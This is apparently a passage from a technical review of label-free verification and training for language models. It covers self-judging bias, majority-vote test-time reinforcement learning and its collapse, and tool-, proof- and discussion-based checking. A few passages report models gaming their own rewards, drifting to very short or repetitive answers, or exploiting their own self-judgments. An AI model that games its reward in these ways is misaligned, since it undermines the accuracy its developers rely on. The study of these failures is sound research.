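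Models also tend to make the same mistakes on questions that have settled answers, where surprise can't be the explanation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model (84.3% against 90.5%). Models also share errors when they write programs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of 12 models by Nogueira and colleagues, in which combining five models' programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

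### What the remedies can fix

A checker from a different model family doesn't recognize the generator's text as its own and lacks some of the generator's habits. But family is only a rough guide to how similarly two models judge. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models choose between pairs of responses in seven languages and compared their choices with people's. Judges from the same family agreed with each other barely more than judges from different families. When one of the five best judges was wrong, another of the five was wrong on 69% of the same comparisons. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with a single human annotator's preference, so some of these shared errors may be the annotator's.

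It makes more sense to choose a checker by how much its answers differ from the generator's. A developer can compute Lu and colleagues' measure of similarity from the two models' solutions alone, without labels. Choosing for difference can mean choosing a less able checker, because a weak model may differ from the generator simply by being wrong more often. But some loss of ability can be worthwhile. In the 1,000-answer example, a checker that accepts 60% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a precision of 56%, compared with 39.1% for the checker that accepts 90% and 60%.

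Using several judges helps to a degree. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites a finding by Pombal and colleagues that this reduces self-preference without eliminating it.

Asking for the rating in a fresh conversation is the easiest remedy, and Khullar and colleagues' evidence suggests it is effective against the bias they measured. Developers may still ask in the same conversation because it's simpler and uses less computation. But a fresh conversation can't supply missing knowledge or change a model's reasoning habits. Lu and colleagues' checkers received only the problem and the answer, and strong models still gained almost nothing from checking themselves.

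Hiding the author's name does less, since the judges in Chen and colleagues' experiments chose their own wrong answers without knowing who had written them. Removing names is still sensible because they may have some influence. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that they bias judges in both directions. Rewording an answer to disguise its style goes further, but there is little favouritism to remove when a judge would find the same error convincing in anyone's answer. On a reading task from a study of such disguises, Roytburg and colleagues found that two of three judges showed no excess preference for their own wrong answers.

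Studies conflict on whether reasoning longer before the verdict reduces a judge's bias toward its own answers. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. With their added control, Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, and some Qwen models became more biased. When Khullar and colleagues gave one model more room to reason about the security of its own code, its bias did not change consistently.

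Tools address missing knowledge most directly, because they bring in evidence from outside the model. Lu and colleagues' checkers helped little on tasks such as matrix multiplication, because checking the product meant computing it again. A calculator could check the product, and its errors would be unrelated to the model's. A search engine can supply a fact that neither generator nor checker has learned. Tools offer less protection when the model chooses what to test. If it writes a program that doesn't account for negative numbers, its tests may well leave them out too, and the program will pass.

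## Agreement among a model's own answers as a training reward

A model that reviews one of its own answers often approves its mistakes, but comparing many of its answers can still help identify the right one. In the Weaver experiments, the most common of 100 answers was right slightly more often than the first one. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses that small advantage to train a model without labels. It rewards the model for giving its most common answer to each question, and it trains on the same questions the model has to answer.

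### How TTRL works

TTRL repeats five steps on a fixed set of unlabelled questions:

1. The model writes 64 responses to each question, choosing its words partly at random so that the responses differ.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label. It doesn't need more than half the votes.
3. The program picks 32 of the responses and rewards those that match the pseudo-label.
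4. A training algorithm, usually Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes the rewarded responses more likely and the others less likely.
5. The updated model answers the questions again, and a new vote sets new pseudo-labels.

If $Y$ is the set of responses to question $x$, the reward for a response $y$ is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{ans}(y) = \text{maj}(Y) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

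where $\text{ans}(y)$ is the final answer in $y$ and $\text{maj}(Y)$ is the most common final answer. The only difference from RLVR is that the vote replaces the label.

The model sees each question many times during training. In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained for ten passes on MATH-500 and for 80 on the much smaller American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) sets.

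TTRL can improve accuracy substantially. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, ran it on four mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 36.3% to 42.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.3% to 57.6% for Qwen3-4B. Some of Qwen3-4B's gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected format, which He and colleagues mention as one explanation for early gains from such rewards.

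Voting requires short final answers that a program can compare. A confidence reward avoids this by using the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. One version is

$$r(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response in tokens and $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for token $t$, given the question and the response so far. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 0.69 when the model is evenly split between two tokens, 0.06 when it gives one of them a 99% chance, and zero when it is certain. The reward is therefore highest when the model is confident throughout, whether or not it is right.

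### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose 35% of a model's responses to a question give the correct answer, 45% give one wrong answer, and 20% give another. In a vote among 64 responses, the more common wrong answer wins about 80% of the time and the correct answer about 17%, with ties making up the rest. With 1,000 responses, the more common wrong answer wins almost every time. TTRL then rewards that answer and makes the correct one less likely.

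GRPO gives each rewarded response more weight when fewer responses agree. If a share $f$ of the responses match the pseudo-label, the average reward is $f$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Each rewarded response therefore gets an advantage of

$$A^+ = \frac{1-f}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

and each unrewarded response gets $-\sqrt{f/(1-f)}$. The last column of the table multiplies $A^+$ by $f$ to show the total push towards the pseudo-label.

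| Share matching the pseudo-label | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not rewarded | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | −3.00 | 0.30 |
| 45% | 1.11 | −0.90 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 2.00 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 3.00 | −0.33 | 0.30 |

Yan and colleagues warn that when agreement is weak, a few responses can have a disproportionate influence on training. If the winning answer gets 10% of the vote, each response that gives it has nine times the weight it would have if that answer got 90%. There are also one-ninth as many of these responses, so their total weight is the same. The total is largest when about half the responses agree, so a contested question like the one in the example changes the model more than one on which nearly all its responses agree.

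### Sharpening

Repeated updates make a model's most common answer even more common, an effect called sharpening. Huang and colleagues analysed self-improvement as sharpening in 2024, and He and colleagues later worked out the implications for majority-vote rewards.

Their analysis uses a common form of reinforcement learning that raises the reward but penalises the model for moving far from its current behaviour. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the most common answer has probability $p$, and training continues until the best trade-off between reward and penalty, its new probability is

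$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

This multiplies the odds of the most common answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. The probabilities of the other answers fall, but their ratios to each other stay the same. The table applies this to the 45/35/20 example, assuming that the penalty is set so the odds double each round and that the 45% answer wins every vote.

| Rounds | Winning wrong answer (%) | Correct answer (%) | Other wrong answer (%) |
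|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 62.1 | 24.1 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 76.6 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 86.7 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 96.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

In practice, each round takes a single training step, which covers only part of this distance. Under the theorem, an answer's probability approaches 100% if it wins every vote and its probability rises at every step. The model stops giving other answers, while the relative probabilities of the ways of reaching this one stay the same. This makes the model reliable on that question if the answer is right, but eliminates the correct answer if it is wrong. He et al. extend the argument to confidence rewards, which also reinforce outputs the model was already likely to give.

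The theorem's result depends heavily on the assumption that the same answer wins every vote. In the example, the correct answer wins about one early vote in six, and each win raises its probability. A few lucky votes could make it the most likely answer. The theorem applies once a winner has emerged, but which answer wins may depend partly on chance.

To see how often training changes a model's most probable response, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, that response stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. It changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

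### Why training helps and then harms

He and colleagues trained the same model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with rewards based on labels. At first, the majority-vote run matched and sometimes beat the labelled run on separate competition problems. Later, its responses agreed with each other more and more, but fewer were correct. The reward kept rising, so a developer without labels would not have seen the drop in accuracy.

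The researchers compared five rewards based on agreement or confidence and tuned four training settings. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The rewards failed in different ways:

- Majority voting declined slowly. So did self-certainty, a confidence reward that measures how far the model's predictions are from treating every token as equally likely.
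- A reward for the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability.
- Entropy rewards led to repetition, because a phrase that the model has just written is easy to predict.

When He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, runs with 128 or fewer stayed stable, but in runs with 512 or more, the reward began to favour wrong answers. Three repeat runs at each of 32 and 512 problems gave the same results. Training on the 40 problems of a 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) set also avoided collapse and improved accuracy on both that set and AIME. They suggest that a model can memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour much. This fits their finding that the model moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32.

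"Safe" here means that the model's general ability survives. In another run, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the most common answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was correct, yet accuracy on AIME and AMC problems had improved. The run produced a better model but failed as a way to answer those 32 problems.

He and colleagues also use collapse to compare models before training them with labels. They define the Model Collapse Step as the step at which reward accuracy (how often the majority-vote reward matches the one a label would give) falls below 1%. Across seven models from three families, those that took longer to collapse gained more from later training with labels. In one setting, the collapse steps ranged from 14 to 195, and measuring them took less than a fifth of the tokens that labelled training would have used.

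He and colleagues say that the measure requires no labels. Training can be done without them, but finding the step at which the model collapses requires them, because the paper defines reward accuracy by comparing each reward with the true one. A developer without labels would need some other sign of collapse.

In He and colleagues' tests, rewarding a model when it judged its own answer correct worked better than an entropy reward. The tests used Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Around step 200 the rewards became less accurate, apparently because the model had begun to exploit its own judgments, but their accuracy then recovered and the model kept solving more puzzles. An instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from just above 60% to more than 80%. The base version learned with only one of the two ways of asking for a judgment.

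This is one of the best tasks for self-verification, because checking a solution takes only a few sums, which a program could do perfectly. Even so, reward accuracy for the base models settled only somewhere above 50%. The experiment doesn't show that self-verification would stay stable on ordinary mathematics problems, where strong models gain little from checking themselves.

### Correct answers that disappear

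TTRL can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on many individual problems. Lin and colleagues tracked three models' results on each problem during TTRL. Across MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably, and training mainly made them more consistent on those. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved.

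The damage was greatest in the weakest model. On MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of problems for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Llama's average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the losses. If the figures are comparable, its accuracy on the other problems must have risen by at least 18 points on average.

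Lin and colleagues conclude that losses outnumber genuine learning by 31 to one. That ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because a problem counted as learned only if the model had been unable to solve it before, but counted as a loss whenever accuracy fell. A problem that went from 40% to 90% correct, for example, would not have counted as learned.

The researchers then looked at problems that the model ended up answering wrongly or less accurately. For Llama on MATH-500, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes on these problems but almost none in the last third of training. Some decline was inevitable because the problems were selected by their outcome. More importantly, the problems rarely recovered. The correct answer was common enough early on for training to reinforce it, but later it hardly appeared in the samples.

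The flip rate, which is the share of questions whose winning answer changes from one step to the next, gives some warning and needs no labels. In the 45/35/20 example, the winner changes often at first, but once the leading answer reaches 62%, the correct one almost never wins a vote of 64. Lin and colleagues found that correct answers made up 41.1% of Llama's samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it had dropped. But the flip rate also drops when a model settles on the right answer, so it can show that the model has settled on an answer but not whether that answer is correct.

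### Wrong votes that cancel out

The sharpening theorem treats each question separately, so it doesn't explain some results. The vote of 64 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH-500 problems before TTRL and on 85.2% afterwards. If training only made each question's most common answer more common, the vote would hardly have improved. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that it improved because training on one question also teaches the model about others.

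A training step adds up the gradients from a batch of questions, where a question's gradient is the direction in which its rewards push the model's parameters. Every question changes the same parameters, so in batches of 64 to 128, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. One wrong pseudo-label therefore has little effect, but many wrong ones matter if they all push the parameters in the same direction.

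Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ questions in a batch have wrong pseudo-labels. Let $\rho_g$ be the average alignment between the gradients of different questions when the rewards come from labels, and $\rho_e$ the alignment between the errors that wrong votes add. An alignment of zero means that they have no direction in common. If the errors are as large as the gradients themselves, the ratio $R$ of the misdirected part of the step to the correct part is

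$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\rho_g}$$

Suppose 30% of votes are wrong and $\rho_g = 0.02$, close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured in one model. If the errors are unrelated, $R$ is 22% for a batch of 256 and 8% for a batch of 2,048. If the errors are as aligned as the gradients, $R$ is 35% and 31% for those batches, and it stays at or above 30% for any batch size.

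Wilson and colleagues measured the gradients of five Qwen and Llama models and found that errors from majority voting were about as unrelated as errors from random rewards. They then estimated the cosine between the average update from each reward and the average update from labels. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means the reward's update points away from the correct direction. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Sampling error can push estimates slightly above 1.

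| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward (%) | Cosine with the label-based update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 0.997 |
| Labels, about 20% flipped at random | 20.4 | 1.011 |
| Labels, about 20% flipped according to response length | 20.4 | 0.287 |
| Labels, about 30% flipped according to response length | 31.4 | −0.129 |
| Score from a separate reward model | Not applicable | 0.982 |
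| Self-certainty | Not applicable | 0.902 |

Random errors did no lasting damage to the direction, but the same number of errors following a common rule nearly destroyed it. This also helps explain why confidence rewards are riskier than votes. A confidence reward favours confident responses on every question, so its errors add up.

Majority-vote training on some questions also corrected a model's wrong majority answers on others. After 20 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base had the right majority answer on 13 of 66 hard MATH-500 problems where it had been wrong, and it had not trained on those problems. That was about three times as many changes as resampling without more training would produce.

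For the main model, the researchers measured update directions on only 164 of the 256 questions in the first batch. They had to leave out questions whose responses were all right or all wrong, because labels give no update there. Majority voting can still reward a wrong answer to a question the model never solves, so the comparison misses the effect of those rewards.

Training with labels also improved accuracy more than training with majority-vote rewards. After 20 steps, the majority answer was right on 84.5% of MATH-500 problems with labels and 77.2% with majority-vote rewards, up from 74.7% before training. Over nine consecutive steps, the errors accumulated slightly faster than they would have if they were independent from step to step. The runs were far shorter than He and colleagues' most stable run, which collapsed after 1,000 steps.

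### Whether the findings conflict

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why a vote can be wrong. The model may favour a wrong answer, in which case the error is systematic. Or it may favour the right answer but lose the vote by chance, which is a sampling error. For questions with two possible answers, let $b$ be 1 if the model's favourite is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $v$ be the chance that a sampled vote doesn't pick the favourite. The probability of a wrong pseudo-label is

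$$u = b + (1-2b)v$$

More samples reduce $v$ towards zero, which helps if the favourite is right and hurts if it is wrong. When 60% of a model's answers are right, a vote over 65 answers picks the right one about 95% of the time. When 40% are right, the vote is right only about 5% of the time, so a single answer chosen at random would be a better pseudo-label.

A model can have a settled wrong answer to each of a hundred questions for a hundred unrelated reasons. These errors are systematic in Wang and colleagues' sense, and more samples won't correct any of them, but their effects on the shared parameters can still cancel. A habit such as forgetting negative solutions is different because it affects many questions in the same way. The difference between Lin and colleagues' results and Wilson and colleagues' results may therefore not be that the former reflect systematic errors and the latter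 reflect sampling errors that average out.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different outcomes. Wilson and colleagues looked at the direction of each update and at questions outside the training set, while Lin and colleagues looked at the training questions, which the model saw repeatedly. Errors that cancel across a batch don't cancel on one question if the same wrong answer wins the vote on every pass. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail when training repeats the same questions long enough for errors to build up. Both results appeared in the run on 32 questions with wrong pseudo-labels, where the model improved on other questions while wrong answers took over on the training questions.

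Training can also turn a sampling error into a systematic one. If an answer the model gives 40% of the time wins a few early votes by luck, the updates can make it the model's most common answer. Wang and colleagues' formula doesn't account for this because it describes a fixed model.

Lin and colleagues' result matters more for TTRL as people use it, because the aim is to answer the training questions. Wilson and colleagues' result is more encouraging for developers who want a generally better model and have many varied questions, but it doesn't yet show how long they can train before the errors dominate.

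### Repairs that add no new information

Some repairs use only the votes and probabilities the model already produces. They can make training more cautious, but they can't distinguish a confident right answer from a confident wrong one.

Yan and colleagues accept a pseudo-label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 points. They also penalise answers that are both rare and unusually uncertain. In the 45/35/20 example, the method would accept no pseudo-label if the votes matched those shares exactly, because the lead is only ten points. Sampled shares vary, though, so in a vote of 64 the leading wrong answer would clear both thresholds about 38% of the time, and the correct answer about 2%. If the model gave the same wrong answer 70% of the time, the rule would nearly always accept it.

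Across five benchmarks, this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy to 49.3%, compared with 41.6% for ordinary TTRL with the same number of samples. About 70% of that difference came from Minerva, a science and mathematics benchmark where TTRL had broken down. For Qwen2.5-3B, the method improved on TTRL by 1.6 points.

Lin and colleagues respond to the flip rate with a method that lowers rewards while the winning answer keeps changing, gives small rewards to common runners-up, and skips some updates once a formerly contested answer dominates. Compared with TTRL, it raised average accuracy by 2.1 to 5.1 points across three models and cut the share of problems on which Llama got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. Wang and colleagues instead make updates more conservative when the vote is close. They say this addresses sampling errors, but that correcting systematic errors generally requires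 outside information.

### Running code

A calculation can contradict a popular answer. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a verifier model turns each solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the result matches the solution's answer, the solution gets more votes, typically five instead of one.

Suppose the code confirms 60% of the correct solutions in the 45/35/20 example and 20% of the wrong ones. For every 100 solutions, the correct answer has 119 votes, and the two wrong answers have 81 and 36. If the code confirms 50% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, the leading wrong answer still wins by 117 votes to 105. The repair therefore works only if the code is much more likely to confirm correct solutions than wrong ones.

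The method beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark that Liao and colleagues tested. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. The verifier judged that model's solutions correctly only about 73% of the time, which is why giving confirmed solutions extra votes worked better than discarding every solution the code didn't confirm. With a very weak verifier, the pseudo-labels became less stable than those from ordinary voting.

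Code is best at catching calculation errors, because a program that follows a solution's reasoning can repeat mistakes in that reasoning. Liao and colleagues got a much larger gain when the tool could check solutions against the conditions in the question. They used a logic solver to test the model's solutions to puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth, a task where checking is clearly easier than answering. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%, while TTRL lowered it to 48.6%.

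Where the tool enters the process also matters. When the researchers let the model run code while answering and then took a majority vote, the model did worse than with ordinary TTRL. They think some of the agreement came from shared mistakes in using the tool, which training then reinforced.

### Proving the voted answer

A formal proof is stronger evidence than a calculation. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, let the vote propose an answer and then try to prove it in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Other models translate the question and answer into Lean and search for a proof. With $\delta = 1$ if the proof succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, the reward for response $i$ is

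$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \delta=1 \text{ and } a_i=\hat{a} \\ 0 & \text{if } \delta=1 \text{ and } a_i\ne\hat{a} \\ r_i^{\text{fallback}} & \text{if } \delta=0 \end{cases}$$

where $a_i$ is the response's answer and $\hat{a}$ is the winner of the vote. Checking only the winner saves computation, but it means that the method can't discover that a less common answer is correct.

A failed proof doesn't show that an answer is wrong, since the translation or the proof search may have failed. When no proof succeeds, training therefore falls back on popularity. The fallback slightly penalises the most popular answer and rewards the more popular of the remaining answers at the expense of the less popular. In the 45/35/20 example, 20 responses would split nine, seven and four. After GRPO's scaling, each response with the winning wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.05, each with the correct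 answer gets +1.06, and each with the other wrong answer gets −1.74. The correct answer gains because it came second, and if it had come third, the fallback would have pushed the model away from it.

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on nine benchmarks, five of them mathematical.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
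|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Another model's verdict | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Another model's answer, used as the label | 35.1 | 32.0 | 41.8 |
| Proof, with no reward if it fails | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof, with the fallback (JURY-RL) | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Proof, with a majority-vote reward if it fails | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |

JURY-RL roughly matched training with labels, but the last row should make readers cautious about differences of a few points. That row's method rewards the winning answer whether or not the proof succeeds. By the published formulas, this is the same reward as in the majority-vote row, yet the results differ by up to seven points. Chen and colleagues interpret the drop as harm from rewarding unproved answers, but chance differences between runs, or some detail of how they implemented the two methods,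 would explain it better. JURY-RL's lead over majority voting is at most 2.8 points in the averages before rounding.

The verifier's precision on the training questions was 84.5%, so about one in six accepted answers was wrong, even though Lean checks proofs very reliably. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to earlier stages, such as translation, where a model can state a slightly different problem and then prove an answer that is wrong for the original question.

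### Asking another model

A second model can supply knowledge that the first one lacks. In *JURY-RL*, 75.9% of the answers the second model accepted were correct, and it accepted 96.1% of all correct answers, compared with 88.0% for the Lean system. Training on its verdicts clearly beat majority voting for only one of the three models. Using the second model's own answer as the pseudo-label did slightly better for each model, though the gaps between methods are small compared with the unexplained seven points.

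Liao and colleagues tested another model as a verifier without letting it run code. On AIME 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model used as the verifier raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy after training from 15.8% to 18.3%, and a 7-billion-parameter verifier raised it to 20.0%. When the verifiers could run code, accuracy was 20.8% and 21.7%, respectively. The smaller verifier could solve only 1.7% of the AIME problems itself, so it was probably not just passing on its own answers.

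When each model instead acted as its own verifier and ran code, accuracy on AIME was 16.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 20.8% with an external verifier. The corresponding figures were 16.9% and 17.1% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and 39.8% and 40.0% for Qwen3-4B. For the last two models, nearly all the improvement over TTRL came from checking with code, and using another model as the verifier added only 0.2 points. The 4.1-point difference for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is little more than one problem, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

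These were general-purpose models with little or no training as verifiers. A verifier trained on expert judgments, such as DeepSeekMath-V2's, brings in more information, but experts have to supply those judgments. Several models can also read one another's answers before voting, but their votes are then no longer independent.

Another model can also add its own bias. The reward model that Wilson and colleagues tested produced an update very close to the label-based one (cosine similarity 0.982), but its errors had a common direction across questions, so a larger batch would not remove that error. The errors of a majority vote mostly cancelled.

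## Discussion among several models followed by a vote

In multi-agent discussion, several models answer a question separately, read one another's answers, revise their own and then decide by majority vote. Many papers call this "multi-agent debate", but it differs from debate before a judge because the models aren't opponents, none is rewarded for exposing an error, and nobody weighs the arguments at the end. The method is worth the extra computation only if reading one another's answers makes the vote more accurate.

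### The original method and its results

The best-known version comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. It works as follows:

1. Several copies of a model, usually three, answer the question independently.
2. Each copy receives the others' responses and gives an updated answer, using them as additional advice.
3. The copies repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds. They almost always end up agreeing, and a vote settles any remaining differences.

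A single copy of an early ChatGPT model solved 67% of 100 arithmetic problems. Accuracy was 69% when several copies voted without discussion and 82% after discussion. On 100 GSM8K problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. In some cases every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, so discussion did more than spread a correct answer that one copy already had. Other groups agreed on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

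Discussion's four-point lead over voting on GSM8K is within the margin of error. Discussion also took at least two responses from each copy, while voting needed only one.

### Why discussion may add nothing

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) argues that voting accounts for most of the benefit. The argument rests on a mathematical model with three assumptions.

The first is that a copy has no fixed answer. It attaches a weight $\alpha^{(k)}$ to each possible answer $k$ and gives that answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. The second is that reading the responses adds one to an answer's weight for every copy that gave it, including the reader itself. If $c_{i,t}^{(k)}$ copies gave answer $k$, then copy $i$ updates its weight to

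$$\alpha_{i,t}^{(k)} = \alpha_{i,t-1}^{(k)} + c_{i,t}^{(k)}$$

The third is that the copies a model reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Identical copies that all read each other meet this condition. If $p_{i,t}$ is copy $i$'s chance of giving the correct answer after round $t$, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{i,t} \mid \alpha_{t-1}] = p_{i,t-1}$$

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. It can move up or down, but its expected next value is always its current value.

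Suppose each of five copies of a model gives the correct answer a weight of 3 and a wrong answer a weight of 2, so each is right 60% of the time. During the discussion, each response adds 1 to the weight of the answer it gives. On average, three of the five responses are correct, so the weights become 6 and 4, and the chance of being right is still 60%. In a particular discussion, that chance could rise to 80% if all five responses were correct, or fall to 30% if none were.

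Adding voters can make a vote more accurate. If five independent copies of a model are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time.

The theorem is about a single copy's accuracy, so it doesn't directly show that a vote after discussion is no better than a vote before it. In this example the vote after discussion is slightly less accurate, at 66.7%, because discussion makes the copies more likely to be wrong together. The chance that all five agree on the wrong answer rises from 1.0% to 1.9%.

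The second assumption is the most questionable. It counts all responses equally, whatever their reasoning, so a clear proof has no more influence than a guess. If models can recognise a correct solution more easily than they can produce one, correct responses should count for more. Doubling their weight in the example raises each copy's expected accuracy from 60% to about 68% after one exchange. Whether discussion helps therefore depends largely on whether checking is easier than answering, which the theoretical model leaves out.

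### What the experiments attribute to voting

Choi and colleagues compared voting with several forms of discussion on seven benchmarks, using five copies of one model. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Best form of discussion, then a vote | 73.8 | 69.9 |

The vote beat discussion with less computation, using five responses per question while two rounds of discussion used fifteen. But for Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from arithmetic (99% against 76%) and GSM8K (94% against 89%). On the other five benchmarks, which cover medicine, logic, common sense and human preferences, the same form of discussion averaged 70.3% and the vote averaged 69.1%.

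The loss on arithmetic doesn't fit the theorem, which predicts no change in a copy's accuracy. A single Qwen answer was right 81% of the time, but the copies' average accuracy appears to have been only 54% after the first exchange. Choi and colleagues point out that accuracy then stayed roughly level on most benchmarks, as the theorem predicts, but most of the loss had already occurred.

Part of the disagreement with the 2023 results may come from how a program extracts the final answer from a response. Choi and colleagues told the models to give the final answer in a fixed format. On GSM8K, Qwen scored 87.1% with one answer, 88.7% after discussion and 94.0% with a vote. With the extraction method from the earlier work, the scores were 66.2%, 75.3% and 67.0% respectively, so discussion scored highest. Discussion may therefore have seemed more helpful than it was, partly because it made answers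 easier for the program to extract.

Stronger models scored about the same with discussion as with a vote alone. Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% on GSM8K with a vote and 94.0% with the best form of discussion. On four benchmarks, three copies of GPT-4 scored within about a point of the vote after one round of discussion.

Choi and colleagues also tried to make discussion more reliable. Having each copy keep its answer if it matched the previous round's majority raised Qwen's average from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below a vote with no discussion. When they used labels to freeze every copy that had reached the right answer, the average was about 83% after five rounds. A reliable signal of which copies are right would clearly help, though freezing also preserves lucky guesses.

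*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports contrary evidence. Discussion beat a vote among three answers in all 12 combinations of four models and three mathematics tasks. The largest gap was for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, where discussion scored 52.6% and the vote scored 41.8%. But the vote again used fewer responses, and three answers often have no majority. A vote among as many answers as the discussion generated would be a fairer comparison.

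### When one participant knows more

The third assumption fails if one participant has found better evidence or used a tool. Suppose four models are each right 60% of the time, and a fifth has used a calculator and is right 99% of the time. If each model's weights add up to five, one exchange raises the four to 63.9% and lowers the fifth to 83.4%, leaving the average at 67.8%. Choi and colleagues prove that the average stays the same whenever every model reads all the others and all the models start with the same total weight.

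Better information therefore isn't enough to improve the group's average. The informed model has to resist changing its answer, or the others have to give that answer extra weight. If the informed model's weights add up to 100 instead of five, it drops only to 97.5% and the average rises to 70.6%. Readers who can inspect the calculation might also give it more weight than an ordinary answer. Even so, four uninformed models can outvote the one with the calculator, and it would be simpler to accept the calculator's result.

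Experiments with mixed groups don't really test this case. Choi and colleagues told copies of Qwen to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer, but telling a model to act as a doctor doesn't give it new medical evidence. On medical questions, the best form of discussion scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. On GSM8K, with a different set of roles, the vote scored higher, 93.7% to 89.0%. Du and colleagues combined ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which solved 14 and 11 of 20 problems alone and 17 together. Twenty problems are too few for a firm conclusion.

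### Training separate copies on a discussion

A discussion also produces text that developers can use for training. *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (2025) fine-tunes models on model-generated content, using benchmarks such as GSM8K, the science questions in ARC, and CommonsenseQA. Subramaniam and colleagues use the answer that wins the final vote as the pseudo-label and train each copy of the model on its own responses.

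Three copies learn to write first answers, each by training on its own first responses that match the pseudo-label. Three other copies, which the paper calls critics, learn to revise. Each critic trains on discussions in which its last response matches the pseudo-label, including some where it started with a different answer. The trained copies then discuss new questions in the same way.

Subramaniam and colleagues trained on 500 questions from each task and tested on 500 others. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the easier MATH problems after one round of training.

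| Method | GPT-3.5 | Phi-3 | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no training | 46.8 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 46.8 |
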